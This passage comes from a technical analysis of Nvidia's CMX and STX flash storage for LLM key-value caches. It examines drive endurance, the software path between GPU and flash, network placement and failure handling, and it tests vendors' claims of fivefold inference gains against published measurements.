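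|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang's enclosure | not specified | 600 TB | 31 | 12.4 TB/s |
| AIC F2032-G6, four DPUs | 32 × 15.36 TB | 492 TB | 38 | 15.2 TB/s |
| STX server | 24 × 15.36 TB | 369 TB | 50 | 20 TB/s |
| STX server | 24 × 30.72 TB | 737 TB | 25 | 10 TB/s |

The AIC box has the right number of processors, but 600 terabytes across 32 drives would be 18.75 terabytes each, which is not a usual size. Across 24 drives, it would be 25 terabytes each, close to the 25.6 terabytes common in drives that can withstand heavy writing. Twenty-four of those would hold 614 terabytes. But according to Patel and colleagues, the 24-drive servers have two BlueField-4s, while Huang's enclosure has four. Huang may have rounded the figure, or Nvidia may have changed the design between January and March. Nvidia's March description of the POD doesn't include storage capacity, so the figure of 16 terabytes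 per GPU may no longer apply.

If it does, the POD needs 50 STX servers with the smaller drives or 25 with the larger ones. These would fill just over three racks or about one and a half, respectively. Either would fit within the 14 or 15 racks that the earlier estimate left for CPUs, storage and networking.

Larger drives save space but reduce total speed. All the options in the table fall short of the 28.8 terabytes per second that the GPU servers could take in together, and the STX servers with 30.72-terabyte drives would supply about a third of that. The limit is each STX server's four network adapters, which fifteen of the fastest current drives can saturate. An operator whose users return often may therefore want more STX servers than it needs for capacity alone.

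### How a busy cache wears out flash

A flash cell stores data as electric charge behind a thin insulating layer. The drive must erase old data before it can write new data in the same place, and each cycle damages the insulation slightly, while reading does very little harm. This wear hardly matters for most files, because servers read them far more often than they change them. It matters more for a KV cache, because data from new conversations constantly replaces data from old ones.

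Manufacturers rate endurance in drive writes per day (DWPD), the number of times a customer can fill the whole drive every day until the warranty ends, usually after five years. The rate that a workload demands is:

*DWPD = data written per day ÷ drive capacity*

A 15.36-terabyte drive rated at 1 DWPD can accept 15.36 × 365 × 5 = 28,032 terabytes over five years.

Running the 126-layer model, the four-GPU server from the previous section can process 25,000 new tokens per second, not counting the work of attention, and each token adds 258,048 bytes of cache. If the software writes all of this cache to flash, it writes 6.45 gigabytes per second, or 557 terabytes per day. At 16 terabytes per GPU, the server's share of the flash is 64 terabytes, so the writes amount to 557 ÷ 64 = 8.7 DWPD. A drive rated at 3 DWPD for five years would reach its limit after about 21 months, and one rated at 1 DWPD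 after about seven months.

This is a severe case because it assumes the server does nothing but prefill all day. If prefill takes up only 37.6% of the time, as in Fu and colleagues' replay, the demand falls to 3.3 DWPD, just above what the more durable drives allow.

Compressing the cache reduces drive wear by much less than it reduces cache size. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash needs only 890 bytes of cache per token, a 290-fold reduction, but the same server can process about 1.25 million of its tokens per second. Constant prefill would still write 96 terabytes per day, or 1.5 DWPD, so wear falls only about sixfold.

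The same rate determines how long a cache lasts. If the flash is always full and the software deletes the oldest data first, a conversation's cache survives for 24 ÷ DWPD hours. At 8.7 DWPD, it lasts less than three hours. Drives rated at 3 DWPD suit an operator who keeps caches for eight hours, and drives rated at 1 DWPD suit one who keeps them for a day. DeepSeek's 72-hour guarantee corresponds to a third of a drive write per day.

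Wear may therefore be one reason Nvidia allocates so much flash. By the previous section's estimate, keeping paused caches for an hour takes about 1.7 petabytes per POD. With only that much flash, the software would overwrite all of it about 24 times a day. Across Nvidia's 18.4 petabytes, the same amount of data comes to 2.2 drive writes per day, which durable drives can withstand.

An operator can also reduce writes to flash by holding new cache blocks in main memory first. With traffic like Alibaba's API requests, where blocks soon lose their use, software that held them for two minutes could discard nearly all of them without writing them to flash. This avoids fewer writes in coding sessions because users come back after longer pauses.

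The drive adds to the wear by copying data internally. Flash can erase data only in large blocks, so if a block contains both old and current data, the drive has to copy the current data elsewhere before erasing the block. KV cache should cause relatively little copying, since the system never edits a stored key or value and can delete a whole conversation at once. This depends on the drive keeping data that will expire together in the same blocks. A recent standard, NVMe Flexible Data Placement, lets software specify which data belongs together.

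### Drives for KV cache

Kioxia, a Japanese flash manufacturer, has launched the CM10, a drive made with CMX in mind. It supports Flexible Data Placement and comes in versions rated for 1 and 3 drive writes per day, according to Mellor (2026), in *Kioxia launches KV caching SSD and AI-focussed fingernail drive*. Capacities range from 1.6 to 61.44 terabytes, depending on the drive's format. The QCT server from March takes drives in the slim E3.S format, which Mellor expects to reach at most 30.72 terabytes.

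The CM10 reads up to 28.4 gigabytes per second sequentially and can handle 6.29 million small random reads per second. Manufacturers normally measure small reads at four kilobytes each, which would make about 26 gigabytes per second, so the drive loses little speed when data is scattered. This hardly matters for the 126-layer model, where a block of 16 tokens takes up about four megabytes. A 16-token block in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash takes up 14 kilobytes, so fast random reads matter more as caches shrink.

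Kioxia also sells the CM10 with a cold plate for liquid cooling, which suits a rack that Nvidia designed to run without fans. The AIC box still uses air cooling, with thin vents between every pair of drives.

Two competitors have announced drives with similar speeds. Micron's 9650 reads up to 28 gigabytes per second and Samsung's PM1763 up to 28.4, and both store three bits in each flash cell. Mellor mentions CMX support only for the Kioxia drive, but Supermicro plans to test drives from Micron, Samsung and Phison for its STX server, so Kioxia's is unlikely to be the only drive used for CMX.

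Much larger drives, which hold 256 terabytes and store four bits per cell, are also available. A single AIC box of them holds about eight petabytes, so three boxes would exceed the whole 18.4-petabyte allocation for a POD. But together those three boxes could send only 1.2 terabytes per second, about 4% of what the GPU servers can take in. Four-bit cells also wear out after fewer erase cycles than three-bit ones. These drives are therefore better suited to conversations that users may resume days later than to the cache of an agent waiting for its next tool result.

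## How stored context travels between flash and GPU

A serving program such as vLLM doesn't write to these drives directly. It divides the KV cache into blocks, each with the keys and values for a fixed number of tokens, and other software moves the blocks. Nvidia's design uses three programs for the move:

| Program | Job | Source code |
|---|---|---|
| KV Block Manager (KVBM), part of Dynamo | Tracks blocks and chooses when to copy them | Open, under the Apache 2.0 licence |
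| NIXL (NVIDIA Inference Transfer Library) | Carries out the copying | Open |
| DOCA Memos | Stores and fetches blocks through BlueField-4 processors | Nvidia describes open interfaces, but not open code |

### From the GPU to the flash

According to Nvidia's *KVBM Design*, the block manager (KVBM) takes a block from a list of free ones and fills it token by token. When the block is full, KVBM gives it a sequence hash, a short number that identifies it. The hash has to reflect all the text up to that point, as the keys and values do. KVBM then registers the block, which makes it available to other requests. If two conversations begin with the same instructions, their first blocks have the same hash, and each pool of memory needs only one copy.

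KVBM can copy a block elsewhere before the GPU's memory is full. Nvidia's *KVBM* describes the program as a write-through cache, which copies new data to the next storage level as it arrives. A block can therefore be on flash long before it leaves HBM, and evicting it then only requires marking its space as free. The drawback is extra wear on the drives, because some of those blocks will never be used again.

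A block is copied from the GPU to storage in two steps. First, the serving program requests a copy from GPU memory to the server's main memory. Once the block is there, KVBM can queue a second copy from main memory to storage. On the way back, blocks can go directly from the drive to the GPU.

The KVBM documentation covers local drives and remote storage but lists no separate tier for CMX. Nvidia is still changing this software. In November, the AI-written summary of an article by Nvidia (2026) described a "KV Cache Runner" that moves blocks between tiers. NTT docomo Business' *KV Cache Deep Dive* (2026) lists the runner at version 0.2.0, separately from Dynamo 1.7.0. It isn't clear whether the runner replaces KVBM or works alongside it.

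For the second copy, KVBM gives NIXL a list of source and destination addresses. The serving program has already registered large areas of memory with NIXL at startup, because each registration can require a slow call to the operating system. According to Nvidia's introduction to the library, NIXL picks a suitable transfer method, starts the transfer and returns control at once. The GPU keeps computing while the data moves, and the calling program checks on the transfer later. *Understanding CMX (Context Memory eXtension) in Data Storage for AI*, from the drive manufacturer Solidigm, says NIXL also handles the timing of transfers, but according to Nvidia, the calling program, here KVBM, controls the timing.

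With remote storage, NIXL passes the request to the storage system's client software on the same server rather than contacting the drives itself. Storage companies' products can differ at this step.

In Nvidia's own version, the client appears to be DOCA Memos. Nvidia says on its product page that Memos offers "simple key-value APIs". A program stores each block under a label, called a key, and later uses the same key to retrieve it. (These keys are unrelated to the keys used in attention.) There are no folders, file names or positions within a file. This suits KV cache because every block already has a unique hash and never changes once it is full.

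Memos's internal workings are harder to describe. Nvidia's *Changes and New Features*, the notes for the DOCA release before October's version 3.6, lists changes to six of the framework's components but doesn't mention Memos.

The request next reaches the GPU server's BlueField-4 DPU, which acts as the initiator. Nvidia's *DOCA SDK Documentation* shows the general pattern with a simplified storage program, in which the host sends a request to its DPU, the DPU contacts the remote target by RDMA, and the data moves directly to or from the host program's memory. The server's CPU still runs the software that makes the request, but it doesn't copy the data. According to the storage company DDN, quoted in *FMS Storage Ticker* (Mellor, 2026), a GPU often has to go through the CPU to fetch data.

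At the other end of the network, a BlueField-4 in the flash enclosure receives the block as the target. It checks the data for transmission errors, encrypts it and writes it to a drive. Dedicated circuits handle encryption and error checks at up to 800 gigabits per second, so neither should slow the link. The DPU in the GPU server can also encrypt the data, but Nvidia doesn't specify which end does it by default.

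When KVBM registers the stored copy, it publishes an event of about 100 bytes with the block's hash, size and location. Other programs, including a storage company's own, can subscribe to these events and build an index from them.

### Finding the block again

When the agent's next call arrives, the software splits the text into blocks, hashes them the same way and looks up the hashes in order. It can reuse every block before the first missing one.

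Dynamo's router then chooses a server. Without shared flash, it would favor one that already has the conversation in HBM or main memory, even if that server is busy. With CMX, an idle server could load the same cache in a fraction of a second. To compare these options, the router needs data on what the flash holds. *Session-Aware Agentic Inference with NVIDIA Dynamo* (Dhanani, Li and Chung, 2026) reports that this capability was still experimental in October. The hardware therefore allowed pod-wide sharing before the router could take full advantage of it.

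Dynamo has also begun to track whole sessions instead of single requests. The coding agents Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode already send session labels with their calls, and Dynamo converts these into its own session ID. A sub-agent's session usually includes its parent's ID. Dynamo can then identify idle blocks belonging to an agent that is waiting for a tool and will probably return. Dhanani and colleagues also describe a proposed interface, KvHint, through which Dynamo would signal to the serving programs which caches to keep or move.

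KVBM sends events in batches, for example every ten seconds or at a rate that varies with the load, so an index built from them is always slightly out of date. This matters little when a tool finishes quickly, because a block only a few seconds old is probably still in HBM.

### Loading ahead of decode

Nvidia places prestaging before the decode phase, but when a conversation resumes, the stored context has to arrive earlier. The model first has to run prefill on the new tool result, and processing those new tokens requires the keys and values of all the old ones.

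The GPU doesn't need the whole cache at once, because it works through the model's layers in order. It can start on the first layer while the others are still arriving, and KVBM has a scheduler that ties transfers to the completion of layers. But loading the median coding context of 119,000 tokens through one DPU takes about 0.31 seconds in the example model, while prefill for the median 875 new tokens takes about 0.08 seconds on the same server. Even with perfect overlap, the GPU would spend most of the loading time waiting, unless it had other requests to process.

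The rest of the delay disappears only if loading begins early. The software can load a cache while the request waits in the queue. It could also load the cache while a tool is still running, but tools finish at unpredictable times, and a cache that arrives too soon takes up HBM that other conversations need.

Main memory is a good place to keep such a cache until it is needed. According to Nvidia, each Vera CPU has up to 1.5 terabytes of memory and a link to the Rubin GPUs that runs at 1.8 terabytes per second. The median context can cross that link in a few hundredths of a second. A server with two of these CPUs could hold nearly 100 contexts of that size if it used the memory for nothing else. In *More Performance From Every Byte*, an article on Nvidia's blog, Elmeleegy (2026) also recommends this memory for paused context, with CMX as the next tier.

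### What the links can carry

The figures below are calculated from line rate, the raw speed of a link. Real transfers will be somewhat slower because packet headers and protocol messages take up part of the capacity.

One 800-gigabit DPU serves a tray of four GPUs and can take in 100 gigabytes per second, so the 18 trays of an NVL72 rack can take in 1.8 terabytes per second. A million-token cache of 258 gigabytes would arrive in about 0.14 seconds, but only if the operator had divided the model across all 18 trays, for example with seven of its 126 layers on each. Sending the whole cache to one tray would take 2.6 seconds.

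The flash can't supply 18 trays at that speed. Huang said in January that each GPU would get 16 terabytes, which makes a rack's share 1,152 terabytes, or about two of his 600-terabyte enclosures. Each enclosure can send 400 gigabytes per second, so together they can send about 0.8 terabytes per second. The table repeats the calculation for the hardware that manufacturers have announced since, assuming the same capacity per GPU.

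| Flash enclosure | Enclosures per NVL72 rack | Combined sending speed | Time for 258 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang's, 600 TB | 1.9 | 0.77 TB/s | 0.34 s |
| AIC F2032-G6, 492 TB | 2.3 | 0.94 TB/s | 0.28 s |
| STX server, 369 TB | 3.1 | 1.25 TB/s | 0.21 s |
| STX server, 737 TB | 1.6 | 0.63 TB/s | 0.41 s |

The STX rows again use the unconfirmed count of four network adapters per server.

All the racks in a POD draw on the same flash, so one rack can exceed its share when the others are using less. When they all load at once, Huang's enclosures would limit each four-GPU server to about 43 gigabytes per second, a tenth of the 440 required in the DeepSeek paper's worst case.

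Ordinary use is less demanding. At 0.77 terabytes per second, a rack can restore 25 median contexts per second, enough for 1,500 sessions that each reload their context from flash once a minute. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose contexts are 106 megabytes, it can restore over 7,000 per second. Writes hardly affect the network. A server that runs only prefill for the 126-layer model produces 6.45 gigabytes of new cache per second, about 6% of what its DPU can send. Ethernet links carry traffic in both directions at once, so these writes don't compete with reads for the server's link bandwidth.

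### Where the enclosures connect

Large GPU clusters usually have a back-end network for east-west traffic and a separate front-end network for north-south traffic. Nvidia wrote in January that the flash would join "the same AI-optimized fabric that serves training and inference", which could mean either network.

Glenn Lockwood, who has written the most detailed outside account of CMX, places the enclosures on the front-end network. He works for VAST Data, a storage company which sells CMX software, and says he has no inside knowledge of the platform. The hardware supports this placement, since the DPU is both the server's front-end adapter and the initiator for CMX. Nvidia probably meant that both networks use Spectrum-X Ethernet. On the front-end network, cache transfers would compete with prompts, documents and model files instead of with traffic between GPUs.

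The position of the CMX enclosures in the front-end network also matters. Designers often oversubscribe such networks, meaning that the servers below a switch can send more data than the links above it can carry, because servers rarely all need outside data at once. Lockwood puts the enclosures below the oversubscribed links, where there is enough capacity for all the enclosures and GPU servers to communicate at full speed.

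Suppose instead that the flash sat above switches with only a quarter of the capacity the servers need. The POD's intake would drop from 28.8 to 7.2 terabytes per second, well below the 12.4 that Huang's enclosures can send. The operator would have paid for flash bandwidth that the GPUs couldn't use. Because the GPUs wait for loads to finish, a brief burst of returning users could leave them idle, and they are expensive.

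The STX rack need not be a bottleneck, because the 32 optical sockets on a single switch tray can carry 6.4 terabytes per second out of it, matching the combined speed of the rack's 64 network adapters. Whether the next switches can carry as much depends on how the operator builds the network. Even a network with no bottleneck can become congested when many enclosures send to the same server at once, so Spectrum-X also needs a way to slow the senders down.

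### What a stateless design has to remember

In January, Nvidia called its approach to KV cache "stateless". On its current product page, it makes the narrower claim that *applications* stay stateless while CMX handles routing and reuse. That claim is easier to defend because some part of the system has to track which drive holds a coding agent's cache, even if the agent doesn't.

To return the right block, the system must track where each block is, whether it is complete, which model produced it, and who may read it. It must also track which old blocks are in use so that it can make room for new ones. KVBM keeps much of this information. It hides blocks that are still being filled, lets several requests share a finished block, and publishes a removal event when it releases one.

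The records can take up a lot of space. In the 126-layer model, a 16-token block takes up 4.1 megabytes, so about 4.5 billion blocks fit on a POD's 18.4 petabytes of flash. At 100 bytes per block, the size of one KVBM event, the index would take up roughly 450 gigabytes. Compressed caches would need a much larger index because their blocks are smaller. A 16-token block of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is only 14 kilobytes, so a full POD would hold 1.3 trillion of them and need an index of about 130 terabytes.

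Using larger blocks of 4,096 tokens solves this by shrinking the index for the DeepSeek model to about half a terabyte. But KVBM registers only full blocks, so after a long pause the GPU might have to recompute up to 4,095 tokens at the end of the conversation. Recomputing them takes the example server only about three milliseconds for this model.

Lockwood suggests reducing central bookkeeping by having the DPUs share a distributed hash table, in which a block's hash determines which machine keeps the record of it. Because finished blocks never change, the software wouldn't need locks to prevent two servers from editing one at the same time. He thinks detecting failures would be the hardest part. If one DPU marks a machine as failed and another doesn't, they may look for the same block in different places.

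"Stateless" is perhaps most accurate for describing what happens in a crash, because the system holds plenty of state but can tolerate losing it. If the index disappears, the blocks are useless until the software rebuilds it, but the GPUs can recompute the caches from the text in the meantime.

### How storage companies build it

VAST's storage software normally runs on separate controllers, but for CMX it runs on the BlueField-4 DPU of every GPU server, so the enclosures need to do little more than make their drives available. NAND Research's *VAST’s Novel Approach to NVIDIA’s new CMX Inference Context Memory Storage Platform* explains that each copy of the software can reach every drive and can read or write without coordinating with the other copies. In many conventional systems, each storage server manages part of the data, and requests that span several parts create extra traffic between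 servers.

In VAST's version, data moves directly between GPU memory and the remote drives. VAST estimates that its approach cuts the power used for KV cache operations by 75%. NAND Research finds this plausible but notes that nobody could check it before Vera Rubin systems were in production. VAST demonstrated running on a DPU before CMX, using the previous BlueField generation in 2023.

VAST's interface also differs from Nvidia's. Its DPU software presents the flash to the server as a file system, through a standard called virtio-fs, and NIXL reads and writes files. Nvidia describes a key-value interface through DOCA Memos. Lockwood points out this inconsistency but doesn't resolve it. Both can work with Dynamo because NIXL supports files and other kinds of storage. A file interface lets VAST reuse its existing software, while a key-value interface can omit file-system bookkeeping that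 the cache doesn't need. No published measurements compare the two on the same hardware.

WEKA, another storage company, already sells a KV cache product called Augmented Memory Grid, which runs on ordinary GPU servers and can pool the drives inside them. Fox, who writes for WEKA, presents it in *Demystifying the BlueField-4 & Inference Context Memory Storage Announcement* as something customers can use now, with CMX as a later option. Fox says WEKA would recommend BlueField-4 only where it is cheaper, faster and more efficient than existing servers.

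According to Lockwood, moving WEKA's software to CMX enclosures would sacrifice much of its advantage, which comes from using the fast back-end network and drives close to the GPUs. With remote enclosures, its data-protection traffic would run over the front-end network instead. He expects WEKA to need enclosures with powerful CPUs, which would amount to a separate WEKA cluster. Lockwood works for a WEKA competitor, though his technical argument doesn't depend on that.

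The other partners had revealed less when he wrote. DDN said it used BlueField-4 for metadata, monitoring and control. IBM said the processor would help its Storage Scale software share KV cache, but didn't explain how. Dell, Nutanix and Cloudian were even vaguer. In November Elmeleegy listed Cloudian, DDN, Dell, Everpure, HPE and IBM among the CMX partners. The list doesn't show whether each company's software runs on the DPU, in the enclosure or on the company's own servers.

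Lockwood, who works for VAST, concludes that it was the only software partner with a concrete plan. But he also predicts, against his employer's interest, that the major AI labs will mostly write their own software, because a cache needs so few of the features that storage companies sell.

Alibaba has built a large KV cache service without CMX. *PolarKV* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2026) describes a pool that divides memory and storage into matching parts and keeps each pair on the same virtual machine. When a block moves from memory to storage, it usually stays on that machine and uses no network capacity. In CMX, every move between a GPU server's memory and the shared flash crosses the network. Alibaba reports that PolarKV shortens the wait for the first token by up to 80%. Alibaba chose this design because network traffic is expensive in a public cloud, so it may offer less benefit in a POD with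 ample bandwidth.

### When loading fails

**Late blocks.** A context is ready only when its last block arrives, and the median context in the example model has about 7,400 blocks. If one read in 10,000 is slow, and slow reads occur independently, about half of loads of that size will include at least one. The software must then wait or recompute. Recomputing 100,000 tokens takes the example server about six seconds, so waiting another second is usually better. If a transfer fails, NIXL reports an error without disturbing the other transfers, and the serving program can recompute the blocks in the failed transfer.

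When flash fills up, the standard rule of deleting the least recently used data often picks the wrong blocks, as it did in Fu and colleagues' replay. Deleting the last block of a conversation makes the GPU recompute 16 tokens, but deleting the first leaves the rest unusable to a program that reuses only unbroken sequences. The software should therefore delete each conversation's blocks starting from the end. Session labels can help it avoid deleting the cache of an agent that is only waiting for a tool.

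**Popular blocks.** Thousands of sessions may begin with the same instructions and so need the same few blocks. If every request went to flash, the drives with those blocks could become a bottleneck while others sat idle. The simplest remedy is to keep a copy in each server's main memory. A POD has only 288 GPU servers, so each popular block would then be read from flash a few hundred times at most, unless servers discarded their copies and had to read it again.

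If an enclosure fails, the damage depends on how the software has distributed the blocks. If they are scattered at random over the 31 enclosures that Huang's figures imply, losing one enclosure removes only about 3% of the blocks, but nearly every long conversation loses some. On average, the first gap comes after about 30 blocks, or 480 tokens, and a program that stops at the first gap would recompute almost everything after it. The surviving later blocks are still correct, so better software could recompute only the missing ones.

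Alternatively, the software could keep each conversation in one enclosure. If an enclosure failed, that would destroy about 3% of conversations and leave the others intact. Loading needn't be slower, because one enclosure can send 400 gigabytes per second and a GPU server can take in only 100. However, some enclosures may end up with far more active conversations than others.

Cached keys and values depend on the model's weights, so after even a small update the same text produces different numbers and the old cache is no longer valid. Error checks won't catch this because the stored data is undamaged. If the hash covered only the text, the system would find a match and load the outdated keys and values, and the model's answers could get worse without any error message.

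The block's name therefore has to identify the model version as well as the text. KVBM allows an extra value, called a salt, at the start of each hash, which an operator could use to identify the version. The number format also has to match. The way the model is split across GPUs has to match too, unless the software can convert between layouts. *KVBM Design* describes one server that divides the model four ways and another that divides it eight ways. They exchange descriptions of their memory layouts before the transfer, which would otherwise corrupt the data.

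Correct naming prevents wrong answers, but it also means that a model update makes every existing cache useless at once. An operator can reduce the effect by moving users to the new version gradually or letting open sessions finish on the old one.

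## What the claims of faster inference rest on

Storing the KV cache doesn't make a GPU any faster. It saves time only where the GPU would otherwise recompute old text or sit waiting for it, so the benefit depends on how much time a system was losing before. Nvidia has published four figures:

| Claim | Product | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 times the tokens per second | CMX | "traditional storage" |
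| Up to 5 times the power efficiency | CMX | "traditional storage" |
| 4 times the energy efficiency | STX | "traditional CPU architectures for high-performance storage" |
| 2 times the pages ingested per second | STX | not stated |

Nvidia made the power claim for CMX in January, when it launched the platform. It added the claim about tokens in its technical article that month and published the two figures for STX in March. It doesn't give a model, context length, hit rate or test setup for any of these claims. Solidigm, which sells drives for CMX and would benefit from a convincing number, notes that the workload, configuration and baseline "have not been publicly disclosed".

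"Traditional storage" could mean a file server that keeps the caches but delivers them slowly, or a system that keeps no caches and recomputes everything, as in Solidigm's own comparison table. In the second case, much of the gain would come from storing the caches at all, which products that run on ordinary servers already do.

Nvidia first gave the fivefold figures for hardware that used Grace as the storage processor. It switched to Vera in March, but in June it was still advertising "up to 5x" for both speed and power. A measured figure would probably have changed with the processor, so this one looks more like a design target or a projection.

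In the June overview, Nvidia applies the fivefold power claim to long-context inference as a whole, but the table below limits it to "KV cache operations". If storage used 5% of a data center's electricity, making it five times as efficient would save 4% of the total. A fivefold gain for inference as a whole would require the GPUs to produce five times as many tokens per watt. That is nearly the same as the throughput claim, so buyers shouldn't multiply the two.

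Leaving out backup copies and background checks plausibly saves power, but NAND Research points out that the BlueField-4 processors also use power, and Nvidia hasn't published a power figure for a complete enclosure.

The claim about pages probably refers to pages of documents, since Nvidia applied it to "enterprise AI data". If so, it concerns how quickly a company can prepare its files for search, which has little to do with context memory.

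### What a fivefold gain requires

Let *p* be the share of GPU time that goes to recomputing old text and waiting for storage. If better storage removes all of that loss, the same work takes 1 − *p* of the time, and:

*gain = 1 ÷ (1 − p)*

A system that loses half its GPU time can double its output by eliminating that loss. A fivefold gain requires *p*, the share of GPU time lost, to be 80%, so the GPUs must have been doing useful work only a fifth of the time. If the new storage removes only nine tenths of the lost time, *p* has to be 89% for the same gain.

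The hit rate limits *p*. Recomputing reusable text can't take a larger share of GPU time than that text's share of the input, because early tokens take no more compute to process than later ones. Waiting for slow storage shouldn't take a larger share either, since well-designed software would recompute the text instead. A workload's best possible hit rate therefore limits its gain. The table applies this limit to hit rates from Chen and colleagues and, for Alibaba, from Wang and colleagues' traces.

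| Workload | Best possible hit rate | Ceiling on the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-service agent (telecom tasks) | 99% | 100 times |
| Coding agent (SWE-bench tasks) | 98% | 50 times |
| Public chat logs | 74% | 3.8 times |
| Questions about a fixed set of documents | 71% | 3.4 times |
| Alibaba chatbot | 62% | 2.6 times |
| Alibaba API | 54% | 2.2 times |
| Open Deep Research | 20% | 1.25 times |

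These ceilings are generous, because they assume that producing the output takes no GPU time and that the old system reuses nothing, even in HBM. Even so, chat, document search, API traffic and deep research can't reach a factor of five. Only agents that keep returning to one long history can, and how close they come depends on how much the old system already reused.

### One coding call, worked through

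The median coding call in Zhu and colleagues' data has 119,000 old tokens, 875 new ones and a 214-token answer. On the 126-layer example model and its four-GPU server, prefill for the new tokens takes about 0.08 seconds. If the server decodes 20 conversations at once and reads HBM at full speed, one conversation's share of decoding takes about 0.12 seconds, which brings the useful work to 0.2 seconds. Recomputing the whole history takes 7.7 seconds, so if only about one call in ten misses the cache completely, the server spends 80% of its time on recomputation.

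Zhu and colleagues' estimates of how hit rates rise with retention time show when this would happen:

| Caches survive a pause of | Hit rate | Recomputation per call | Total server time per call | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 85.4% | 1.07 s | 1.27 s | 1 |
| 5 minutes | about 94% | 0.41 s | 0.61 s | 2.1 times |
| 1 hour | 98.6% | 0.05 s | 0.25 s | 5.0 times |

An operator serving coding agents could realistically get five times the output, as Nvidia claims, by keeping paused caches for an hour instead of deleting them after a minute. Compared with a system that already keeps them for five minutes, the gain falls to 2.4 times. Anthropic's and OpenAI's services had a measured hit rate of 95.7% without CMX, and raising the rate from there to 98.6% on the example server would give about 1.9 times the output.

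The calculation combines a median call with average hit rates, and it favors storage in two ways. First, the example model uses all its parameters for every token, so recomputation takes more computation than in the many current models that activate only a fraction of theirs. Second, the calculation assumes that decoding runs at full memory speed. Real decoding is slower, so it takes up a larger share of the time than it does here.

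Customers would benefit much less, because they also pay list prices for cached tokens and output. This is why even perfect retention would have saved the developers in Zhu and colleagues' data at most 12.8%.

### Measurements with real GPUs

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of inference on a shipping STX system. The nearest substitute is a test in which Wu and colleagues replayed coding-agent runs of up to 64,000 tokens on servers with eight Hopper GPUs each. Each server fetched its caches from a shared flash cluster over one 400-gigabit storage adapter.

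Some of these servers handled prefill and others decode. Usually, only the prefill servers load stored caches, and the storage adapters of the decode servers sit idle. Wu and colleagues let the prefill servers use those adapters too. With two prefill servers and four decode servers, this tripled the storage bandwidth available for loading. DeepSeek-V3.2 then finished batches of agent runs up to 1.87 times as fast.

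They also simulated infinitely fast storage by running a version that skipped every cache transfer. On the large model, their system performed about as well as this ideal. The 1.87-times improvement was therefore close to the most that faster storage could improve on an existing flash cluster, in a workload where 98.7% of the text in an average round was old. By the formula, the GPUs had been losing about 47% of their time, well short of 80%.

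The potential gain was larger with a smaller, 27-billion-parameter model on two servers. The new system was up to 1.78 times as fast as the old one, and the ideal system, with perfect storage, was up to 1.85 times as fast as the new one. If both maxima came from the same run, the ideal system was about 3.3 times as fast as the old one. Longer tool results narrowed the gap because they gave the GPUs more to compute.

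Rubin servers might lose more or less time. They have four times the storage bandwidth per GPU (25 gigabytes per second instead of 6.25), but their GPUs process new tokens much faster. Still, this is the best available evidence bearing on Nvidia's claim, since it compares faster storage with ordinary storage and measures finished work.

Most other studies measure the time to the first token, which leaves out nearly all of decode. In *Building py-kvcache*, Kanichai, De Matteis and Trivedi (2026) ran small models of three and four billion parameters on a single H100 GPU with one flash drive that reads 13.5 gigabytes per second. They wrote their own caching software for this system and had the model produce one token per request.

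On questions about long documents and code, the first token arrived 6.0 to 7.4 times sooner than with full recomputation, and 2.0 to 2.1 times sooner than with the usual practice of caching in HBM. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise either a sevenfold or a twofold gain from these runs, depending on the baseline. In a harder test that alternated between many long conversations, the improvement over HBM caching was 3.1 times.

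On Alibaba's production traces, the flash drive brought no improvement. The average request was shorter than 6,203 tokens, the length below which loading from this drive took longer than recomputing, and the H100's memory already held most of the reusable text. On a weaker GPU with 20 gigabytes of memory, the drive improved performance on the same traces by 1.12 to 1.79 times. The length at which loading becomes faster also depends on how much of the prompt is reusable. With the three-billion-parameter model, 78% of an 8,000-token prompt had to be reusable before loading was faster, but only 8% of an 80,000-token prompt.

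Two further studies compare loading a stored cache only with recomputing it. *A Photonic-CXL Memory Appliance for Scalable KV Cache Management in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that Llama 405B, on eight H200 GPUs, produced its first token 2.1 to 9.7 times faster when it loaded the cache from disk. In *Adaptive KV Cache Reuse for Fast Long-Context LLM Serving* (2026), a seven-billion-parameter model achieved a speedup of 2.05 times with a flash drive. That system deliberately recomputed 15% of the cached tokens to keep the GPU busy while the rest loaded. With a hard disk and a different GPU, the speedup was 1.92 times.

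### How much depends on the software

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025) report in *LMCache* up to 15 times the throughput from their open-source caching program on conversations and document analysis. They work for Tensormesh and the University of Chicago and were testing their own program. Kanichai and colleagues also tested LMCache. It was at least 1.3 times slower than caching in HBM alone on the long documents and code, but about 2.5 times faster on the conversations that took turns.

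The caching built into vLLM did badly on those same conversations because it began loading caches as soon as it found them on the drive. They filled main memory and pushed one another out before the GPU could use them. In one run it read 3.4 terabytes to serve a cache of 465 gigabytes. Kanichai and colleagues' program allowed one early load at a time and read 85 gigabytes. Nvidia's explanation of its fivefold figure depends on "reliable prestaging", but early loading saves time only if the software limits how much of it happens at once.

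The rule for deleting cached data also affects the hit rate. In the replay by Fu and colleagues, a rule that accounted for how long each agent had been idle raised the hit rate from 28.1% to 39.8%, less than half of the possible 82.8%. Prefill took 37.6% of execution time under the standard rule, so eliminating it entirely would have made the runs only 1.6 times as fast.

Applications can also undo the benefit in a way that no storage hardware can prevent. Many drop the oldest part of a conversation to keep it short, which makes the cache for the rest useless. Liu and colleagues found that this can halve the cache hit rate.

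### The industry benchmark and vendors' tests

MLPerf Storage, an audited benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, added a KV cache test in its third version. StorageReview's *MLPerf Storage v3.0* gives the highest result as 1,623 gibibytes (about 1.74 terabytes) of cache reads per second, which the storage company Everpure reached with 51 hosts. The next two systems each reached about 444 gibibytes per second.

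Everpure's result almost matches the 1.8 terabytes per second that all the DPUs in an NVL72 rack can take in. It is also more than twice one rack's share of CMX, which is 0.77 terabytes per second based on Jensen Huang's January figures. Ordinary flash storage can evidently be fast enough, but it may need far more equipment than CMX, which uses about two enclosures per rack.

Everpure also reported 85,736 tokens per second for the eight-billion-parameter Llama model with storage alone, and 67,642 with storage and main memory combined. Adding memory shouldn't make a cache slower, so the results probably come from different setups. They also can't be compared with Nvidia's tokens per second, because the benchmark replaces the model's computation with timed pauses, as Nvidia (2026) explains in an article about its own results, so no GPU has to run.

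Nvidia submitted 20 results in this round, all for AIStore, its open-source storage software. They covered training and saving models during training, and none involved STX or CMX. VAST Data, WEKA and DDN, three of the companies building on STX, didn't take part. Companies skip rounds for many reasons, and STX hardware may not have been ready.

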